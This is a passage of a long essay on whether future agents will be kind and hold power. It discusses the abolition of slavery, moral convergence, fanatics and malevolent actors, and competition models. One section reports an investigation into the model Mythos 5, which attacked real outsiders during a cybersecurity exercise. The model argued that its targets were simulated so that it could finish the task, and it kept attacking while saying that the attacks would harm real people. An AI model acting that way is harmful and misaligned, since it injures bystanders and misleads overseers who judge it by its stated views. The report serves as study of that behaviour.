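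Brown thinks the American Revolution made an antislavery movement possible but did not cause it. Until then, almost everyone in the British Empire except the slaves had benefited from keeping quiet about slavery. In the 1770s American patriots blamed British merchants for it, and the British blamed American planters. Neither side did much about it at first, but slavery had become a political issue.

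The Quakers, a Protestant group that opposed violence and had mixed feelings about wealth, did much of the organising. Many had owned slaves, but they had no fixed creed for church leaders to defend, so members who thought slaveholding was un-Quaker could win over the rest. They first gave up their slaves to keep their community pure, and only later took the cause to other people. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the movement's most important figure in England, was 27 when the campaign began in 1787 and hoped to make his name. Brown thinks almost every abolitionist had some other purpose that mattered to them at least as much as abolition.

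Hundreds of thousands of British people signed abolitionist petitions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Brown pointed out that most of them gave up nothing by signing, because the slaves worked overseas. Few abolitionists asked enslaved people what they wanted, and most still believed in racial inferiority. Their benevolence was real but narrower than a concern for everyone who suffers.

After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain used its power to make other countries stop trading in slaves. British pressure was behind much of the abolition that followed, but Brown goes too far in saying that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. The slaves of Haiti freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791, and their revolt pushed France into its first abolition in 1794.

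In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill relies heavily on Brown to argue that slavery might not have ended without the people who fought it, and that future values may likewise depend on what people do now. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), almost all current scholarship on abolition at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. MacAskill has put the point cautiously, calling abolition "at least arguably" contingent to a significant degree (quoted in *Reclaiming Moral Capital*).

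Brown has made this claim with varying strength. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were very unlikely, given how things stood in the eighteenth. In the other interview he said that today's worldwide consensus against slavery was not inevitable, but added that he was not calling it unlikely. He is most confident that a movement was unlikely to arise at all, and he thinks laws against slavery became far more likely once it had.

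### Whether slavery would have ended anyway

Some people think economic growth would eventually have ended slavery. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that profits from slavery helped finance British industry, and that industrialists turned against slavery once they no longer needed it. Brown says most specialists now reject the crudest version of this argument, since the West Indian plantations were not in decline when Britain abolished the slave trade. He knows of no case in the Americas where slaveholders gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. He also doubts that machines would have ended slavery, since people have kept slaves as servants, soldiers, officials and sexual victims, and better ploughs or looms would not have replaced them in those roles.

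Growth might also have changed what people value. Surveys suggest that as countries become richer and better educated, their people care more about individual freedom. Brown gives this argument no weight, because the richest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, and so was Rome. But those societies had neither mass schooling nor many office workers, so they are not a fair test of the argument. Brown finds another version more plausible, though he doesn't quite believe it. In this version, many abolitionists were rich enough to take part in politics but not rich enough to own slaves, and wider voting rights gave such people more power.

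Others credit new ideas for abolition. Slaveholders had long claimed that enslavement spared captives who would otherwise have died in a just war, and by the late eighteenth century many people found this ridiculous. They had also come to admire strong feeling instead of distrusting it. Brown takes these changes more seriously now than he did when he wrote the book. He is less convinced by the argument that Christianity was bound to lead to abolition. Abolitionists quoted the Gospel, but churches had owned slaves and theologians had defended slavery for well over a thousand years.

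Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticizes MacAskill for crediting abolition to moral change and neglecting revolution, war and the money that governments paid to slaveowners. The criticism is reasonable, because Haiti's slaves won their freedom through revolt rather than their owners' moral reflection, and slavery in the American South ended only after a civil war.

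But abolition supports the hope that careful thinkers will become kind only if ideas caused it. Even if growth or revolt made abolition inevitable, growth would have worked by changing what was profitable, and revolt by making slaves too dangerous to keep. Neither would help victims who are profitable to exploit and cannot fight back.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Brown accepts that nobody can prove what would have happened without the movement. The fact that slavery did end is some evidence that it was bound to. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that abolition was certain and that it had only a one in five chance. Learning that it happened should raise the probability that it was certain to

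0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%

This calculation doesn't explain why it was certain, and it leaves out the thousands of years in which people saw that slavery was troubling and let it continue.

Independent repetitions would be better evidence. Wings evolved several times in unrelated animals, which suggests that natural selection tends to produce them. If several societies that had little contact with each other had developed movements against slavery, that would suggest that something they share leads people to oppose it. But most nineteenth-century campaigns against slavery influenced one another, so they count as closer to one case than to dozens.

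Brown's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested looking at related movements. If campaigns for other oppressed groups had sprung up separately at about the same time, they might all have had the same underlying cause. Brown thinks instead that one campaign led to another. The campaign for women's rights grew out of the one against slavery, and the revulsion against flogging in the Royal Navy partly did too.

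This is fairly strong evidence against the view that slavery collapsed because it had become unprofitable, especially as the abolitionist movement arose when the slave trade was at its height. It does much less to show whether new ideas would have produced a similar movement a century later. The Quakers are probably the best evidence for the role of reflection, since they argued among themselves and then gave up something valuable. But they were a small community with unusual rules about who could dissent.

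### The case against widespread convergence

In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is unlikely that most people with power will come to understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about, even if people have plenty of time to reflect and are free to act on their conclusions.

People with very different moral views now agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may not last once technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims directly. Someone who values only pleasure might want to turn a life into unbroken bliss, while someone who thinks people should get what they want might find that life empty, because the person living it hardly wants anything.

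People also have reasons to go along with their neighbours. The Mormon Church approved of polygamy until the American government put it under heavy pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also not yet reflected much. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions. The walkers are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

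Past moral progress doesn't reassure them much either. People judge the past by modern values, so history naturally seems to have moved in the right direction. Liberal values may also have spread for reasons that will not last. Liberal countries may have happened to industrialise first and win the major wars, or countries may have adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely. Industrial economies may also do better when ordinary people are educated and free, but governments will have less need of such people if machines take over most work.

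Many past reforms came about partly because the victims could protest, strike and persuade. Victims who can't do these things have the least power to make other people benevolent, even though they depend on it most. Chickens are one example, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds might be even worse placed, because their makers could design them never to complain.

Better advice may not help people who don't want to change. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their aims, not whether those aims are wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone buying a birthday present for a partner. After years of ethical reflection, this person might decide that the money should go to a stranger, but few people would want to follow advice to do that now.

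### If morality is objective, and if it is not

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that convergence is unlikely whether or not objective moral truths exist. If such truths exist, they will probably strike most people as strange and demanding. People might learn them and not care, or avoid learning them for fear of having to act on them.

If there are no moral truths to discover, people have nothing outside themselves to converge on. Some philosophers say the right thing for a person to do is whatever that person would want after ideal reflection. But people can disagree about what ideal reflection involves, including how much to trust their first intuitions and how far they are willing to move from their present values. Even two people who end up caring only about happiness would have to agree on which experiences are happiest, including some that nobody has had.

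Most philosophers lean towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. Carini reports in *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality* that 62% accepted or leaned towards realism and 26% towards anti-realism. Among atheists, 59% favoured realism, so religious belief does not explain the majority.

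The survey gives limited support to the hopeful view. A philosopher can be a moral realist and still think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, or that animals hardly matter. The respondents may also have meant different things by "moral realism". *I think there’s enormous variation in what people mean by “moral realism”* raises this concern, although it doubts that philosophers' interpretations differ radically. These philosophers also still disagree, after careful study, about whether there is any moral truth to find.

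### Judging that something is wrong and doing it anyway

Brown found many people who were horrified when they learned about the Atlantic slave trade and then did nothing about it. He thinks this is normal, and that it takes something unusual to make people act on their principles. He compares slavery to eating meat. People know eating meat involves cruelty, he says, but they do it because everybody does.

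Researchers have recently found a similar gap in AI models. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. For the institute's investigation, published in October as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation and gave the model more and more evidence that its target was a real outsider. As the evidence grew, the model became more likely to say, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often when left to carry on with its task. Most of the other models they tested showed some gap of this kind.

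In its written reasoning, the model often gave poor arguments that the target was simulated, while Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly bad arguments that it was real. They think the model probably favoured whichever conclusion would let it finish the task. An explicit instruction not to attack, on top of all the other information, stopped it in most runs but not all.

The experiment covered only cybersecurity tasks, and it relied on what the models wrote about themselves, which may not reflect what drove their behaviour. Some models also suspected they were in a simulation. Still, anyone who had forecast the model's behaviour from its answers would have been badly mistaken.

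### Agreeing only to rule out extreme cruelty

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people will achieve a future close to the best possible one. MacAskill's best guess is that the future, if humanity survives, will on average achieve 5 to 10% of the value it could have. In a short summary of their essay, he says he is setting suffering risks aside and calls this a big caveat. But R, the share of past cruelty that better agents would repeat, measures only cruelty, and a future could contain hardly any torture and still fall far short of the best.

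People may find it much easier to agree on avoiding the worst than on achieving the best. Suppose a near-best future depends on ten moral questions, and two people who reflect separately have an 80% chance of agreeing on each. The chance that they agree on all ten is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

If avoiding extreme cruelty depends on only one of those questions, the chance is still 80%.

Most of the arguments against convergence are also weaker here. People don't object to agony merely because it gets in the way of other goals. Those who value pleasure and those who value getting what one wants may disagree about the ideal life, but both will normally count being burned alive as terrible for the victim. "Don't torture people" also doesn't seem like a strange truth that most people would refuse to learn. And slavery was once normal almost everywhere but is now illegal in every country, although some people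 still practise it in secret.

But people can agree that cruelty is wrong without agreeing on what counts as cruelty or who can be a victim of it. Factory farming spread among people who would have said they opposed cruelty to animals. A rule against *unnecessary* suffering allows whatever someone considers necessary, and slaveholders thought whipping was necessary. If people someday find that painful training is the cheapest way to make artificial minds obedient, many may decide it is necessary or that it isn't really painful.

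Pressure to conform could help enforce a ban on cruelty even among people who privately reject the ban, as it did with polygamy. But a group that no longer needed to trade with others or fear them could return to its earlier cruelty.

A larger difficulty is how many people have to agree. A mostly good future might survive a few powerful dissenters, whereas a single one with enough resources could create a suffering risk. Suppose 100 independent groups control the future, and each has a 99% chance of rejecting extreme cruelty after reflection. The chance that all of them reject it is

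0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Real groups influence each other, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. The majority could also restrain the others, but if nobody can restrain them, even very widespread agreement is not enough.

### Aims that may survive reflection

David Althaus, who researches suffering risks, describes two groups of possible dissenters in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*. Malevolent people have traits such as sadism, psychopathy or spite. Ideological fanatics are certain that they are right and treat anyone who doubts them as evil. Althaus worries about both groups more than about selfish or confused people because they may resist any process that would change their values and may want other people to suffer.

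A sadist isn't necessarily making a mistake. He may enjoy cruelty because he knows exactly what his victim feels, and if Hume was right, no argument can show that his desire is false. Some people with such urges wish they didn't have them, and would presumably get rid of them if they could. Others approve of their urges and regard empathy as weakness. Althaus doesn't know how many people belong to each group, which matters because reflection would make only the first group kinder.

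Fanatics are more likely to depend on false beliefs, as the judges in witch trials did. But a fanatic's ideology usually forbids questioning it, so he may never start the reflection that would change his mind. A comment under the essay quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, who expects that some people will build AI systems to promote their religion rather than to help them question it.

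Careful thought does not reliably prevent people from approving of cruelty either. Thomas Aquinas, one of the most painstaking reasoners of the Middle Ages, wrote that the blessed in heaven will see the sufferings of the damned perfectly, so that they enjoy their own happiness more. He reached this view by starting from the belief that eternal punishment is just and working out what a good person would feel about it, not because he was a sadist in any ordinary sense. He might have changed his mind if he had doubted hell, but reasoning more skillfully from the same beliefs would not have helped.

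Althaus is more hopeful about selfish people who merely tolerate suffering, because others can pay them to switch to a painless method. A person who wants the suffering itself would demand far more to give it up, and might refuse any payment.

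## Whether kind agents would hold the power

Even if most people in the future are kind, the probability P that better agents will hold decisive power could be low. A small chance of bad rulers could also account for most of the danger. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, an essay on whether preventing human extinction is good on balance, argues that most of the expected future harm plausibly comes from cases in which indifferent or malicious agents are in control.

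### Christiano's argument from patience

In 2013 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect P to be high. He argued that anyone who cares about the future has a reason to survive, gather resources and defend them, whatever the resources are for. Competition therefore need not gradually replace kind agents with ruthless ones, as many people fear. *The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik 2013) quotes his example, in which one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. The first agent will compete just as hard as the second and make people happy later, because otherwise the second would take over everything.

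History seems to contradict this, since ruthless people have often beaten kind ones. Christiano attributes this to people and animals acting mostly on short-term aims, so those who wanted to help others did so at once, while those who wanted power pursued it. Kind agents who planned better would see that they need to gain power first.

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, breaks the argument into three premises:

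1. The people who care most about the far future will have the most influence over it.
2. Their values are only modestly worse than Christiano's own, as he would judge them.
3. If people with such values shape the future, it will be good.

Christiano supported the first premise with examples from finance, family life and politics. Suppose two investors start with the same amount and earn 5% a year, but one spends the return while the other reinvests it. After a century, the second has about 130 times as much money as the first. Similarly, people who care about the future may have more children, or use their political influence to shape the government of the next century rather than to win this year's disputes.

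Tomasik thinks far-sighted altruists may well keep some power, but doubts that patience gives them much of an advantage. Companies and rich people already have a strong hold on governments, and he doesn't see how thinking a million years ahead would help anyone displace them. Selfish people who expected to live for billions of years would also be patient. By default, he expects the mix of selfish and altruistic people among the powerful to stay roughly as it is today. That would leave P low, since today's elites tolerate factory farming.

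### Fanatics who also care about the future

Crawford's main objection is to the second premise. Nazis, Maoists and religious fanatics have also cared strongly about the far future, and they wanted a very different one from Christiano's. To see what happens when such groups compete, Crawford uses the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population in group i, fᵢ is the group's growth rate, and f̄ is the population's average growth rate. The left side is how fast the group's share changes. A group gains share when it grows faster than the average and loses it when it grows more slowly. It can grow through births or by winning converts.

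In Crawford's example, altruists (people who care about the far future and roughly share Christiano's values) start at 1% of the population and grow at a rate of 1.5, while everyone else grows at a rate of 1. If these are the only two groups, the altruists make up about 60% of the population by time 10 and eventually nearly all of it. Crawford then adds a group of fanatics who start at 0.2% and grow at a rate of 1.8. Solving the equation gives these shares:

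| Time | Altruists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 7% | 4% | 89% |
| 8 | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| 12 | 12% | 85% | 3% |
| 16 | 4% | 96% | under 1% |

The unit of time could be a year or a decade, depending on how fast one thinks values spread. At first almost everybody belongs to the slow group, so the average growth rate is close to 1 and both of the other groups gain share. The fanatics overtake the altruists at about time 5.4, when each has 11%. The altruists keep gaining share until around time 8.4, when they peak at just over 20%. By then the fanatics have raised the average growth rate to 1.5, and the altruists' share falls from then on.

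A larger head start would only delay this. If the altruists began at 10% instead of 1%, the fanatics would overtake them about eight units of time later.

Crawford chose these rates for illustration and thinks it rather implausible that one fanatical group would keep growing faster than the altruists. But it is also implausible that altruists would always outgrow every fanatical group. The outcome depends on each group's average growth rate over the long run. In a second example, ten fanatical groups start with 9.5% each and take turns growing at a rate of 2, while the other nine grow at 0.8. Altruists start at 5% and grow steadily at 1.5. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the altruists, but each one averages only 0.92, so the altruists eventually outnumber them. This is reassuring only if no group can make its rule permanent while it is briefly growing fastest, and the model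 leaves out that possibility.

It is hard to say which example is closer to the truth. Impartial concern for others may appeal more than fanaticism when people are safe and prosperous, but fanatical movements have spread quickly in times of fear and upheaval. Altruists may currently have better access to the newest technology, but fanatics could catch up and would be less hesitant to use it in drastic ways. Some fanatics might also give up their views if they reflected on them, though they may never do so.

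A group's influence also depends on more than its size. Fanatics are more willing to seize power by force and silence their critics, so even a small group of them can be very dangerous. Altruists have reasons to hold back, because they care how many lives a mistake would affect, know how little they can predict, and may doubt that they would keep their present values after more thought. People with short-term aims have fewer such doubts, and can change the distant future without meaning to. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to take the United States out of the Paris climate agreement.

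Christiano's third premise may also be false. Altruists with complete control might build AI systems that turn out not to share their values, or permanently establish values that they would later have rejected. Crawford concludes that we are deeply uncertain whether the future will be good, meaning that nobody has a principled way to assign it a precise probability. Christiano's argument therefore can't establish that P is high, though this isn't a reason for pessimism.

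### Allies and trade

The growth rates in Crawford's examples don't depend on how other groups respond, but people usually respond to a movement that threatens them. Nazi Germany's conquests brought Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States together against it, although they agreed on little else. Crawford accepts that altruists may gain influence because they are more willing to compromise and cooperate. Altruists can also gain from trade with partners who would not trust a fanatic to keep a bargain.

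Tomasik finds a similar pattern in evolution, where animals that returned favours tended to do better than completely selfish neighbours. Single cells joined into bodies, and people formed tribes, cities and nations.

A fairly mild reaction from other groups would change the outcome of Crawford's first example. Suppose the fanatics' growth rate falls by 0.01 for each percentage point of the population they gain, because more people unite against them. When they reach 30%, their rate has fallen to 1.5 and they stop gaining on the altruists. In the long run, the altruists hold 70% of the population instead of almost none. But fanatics with 30% of the world's people and resources could still cause a suffering risk.

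Alliances mainly protect those who have something to offer an ally. Tomasik expects cooperation among powerful agents to last and even increase, because it helps them succeed, but he is unsure whether compassion for animals or simple artificial minds will survive. Cruel people can be reliable partners, as slave merchants were to their insurers and creditors. The advantages of cooperation are therefore a better reason to expect powerful agents to be trustworthy than to expect them to be kind.

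### Futures that nobody chooses

Perhaps no group's values will decide the outcome. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

The spread of farming is Assadi's main historical example. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases, so most people would probably have refused the change if given the choice. Farming spread because it helped societies hold land, whether or not it made their members better off.

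Digital minds could change in a similar way, and much faster, because their owners could copy the most productive ones. Assadi suggests that they might come to enjoy their work more, or to be more afraid of doing it badly. They might even stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete, which would end their suffering. The amount of suffering in an evolutionary future would therefore depend on whether suffering made anyone more competitive, so evidence about whether slavery and terror were profitable would still matter even if nobody were in charge.

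Assadi warns that people's apparent escape from this sort of pressure may not last. Rich countries keep many practices that put them at a disadvantage, and technology now changes too quickly for competition to weed out the less effective ways of organising a society. Competition would have time to do so if progress slowed. And if economic growth reached a limit while populations kept growing, people might again have little to spare for anything but survival.

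Assadi describes three conditions, any one of which could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Without one, strong coordination between independent powers might do the same. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing by drawing lots for numbered spots and moving along one spot each day, and they enforced the rules themselves. Governments similarly agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

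The third condition is a strong advantage for defenders, which would let a community ignore its competitors and live as it liked. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

If all three conditions are necessary to avoid only in the sense that at least one must hold, the chance that none of them holds is the least probability one can give to an evolutionary future. Suppose there is a 60% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong coordination in that case, and a 50% chance that defenders then have no strong advantage. The result is

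0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 18%

These figures are invented, as Assadi gives none. The true probability could be higher than the product, because a world government might be able to stop the competition but choose not to.

### Whether goodness can compete

Coordination can solve only some of these problems. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes races that everyone would rather avoid from contests in which good values are a handicap. In an arms race, both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons, so they have a reason to agree on limits if they can trust each other to keep them. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such agreements, partly because better technology may make promises easier to enforce.

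The harder case is a rival that values fast expansion for its own sake. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and which might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for something, even making paperclips, would burn up the resources it needed if it copied the locusts. It couldn't bargain with them either, because they don't want to slow down.

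This is a problem for Christiano's claim that kind agents can compete just as hard as anyone else. Carlsmith lists more ordinary handicaps too. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, have vulnerable people to protect, or stop to think while others act. The most competitive strategy might also involve a lot of suffering, which a kind agent would want to avoid.

Kind agents therefore face a trade-off between P and R, the share of past cruelty that better agents would repeat. If they refuse to use forced labour or threats where these work, they may lose power to less scrupulous agents. If they copy their rivals' methods and plan to be kind after they have won, they may keep power but cause much of the same suffering. How much they lose by refusing depends on how much it weakens them and how long the contest lasts. In the replicator equation, a rival growing at a rate of 1.5 takes about 69 units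 of time to double its size relative to a group growing at 1.49, but only about 2.3 units relative to a group growing at 1.2.

Competition can also reward kindness. Someone in Carlsmith's audience pointed out that firms in a market compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to wants in proportion to the money people can spend on them, so the result is good only if the agents with money want good things. Carlsmith also thinks the success of liberal societies over the past century is weak evidence about which political systems would win in the long run.

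A strong advantage for defenders would let kind societies keep what they had. One reader of the talk thought defenders were about 80% likely to have this advantage in space, because distances are so great that whoever reaches a resource first could protect it with little effort. Carlsmith is wary of confident claims about space warfare. But such an advantage would protect cruel societies just as well. Another reader pointed out that if a distant settlement became a source of mass suffering, the advantage would stop anyone else from intervening.

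Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, such as a ban on creating agents with locust-like values. This frightens Carlsmith because a power that can enforce such a ban everywhere might also suppress harmless differences or become a tyranny. Assadi has the same worry about world government and quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind a rival. If people gave such power to rulers they wrongly believed to be kind, they might never be able to take it back.
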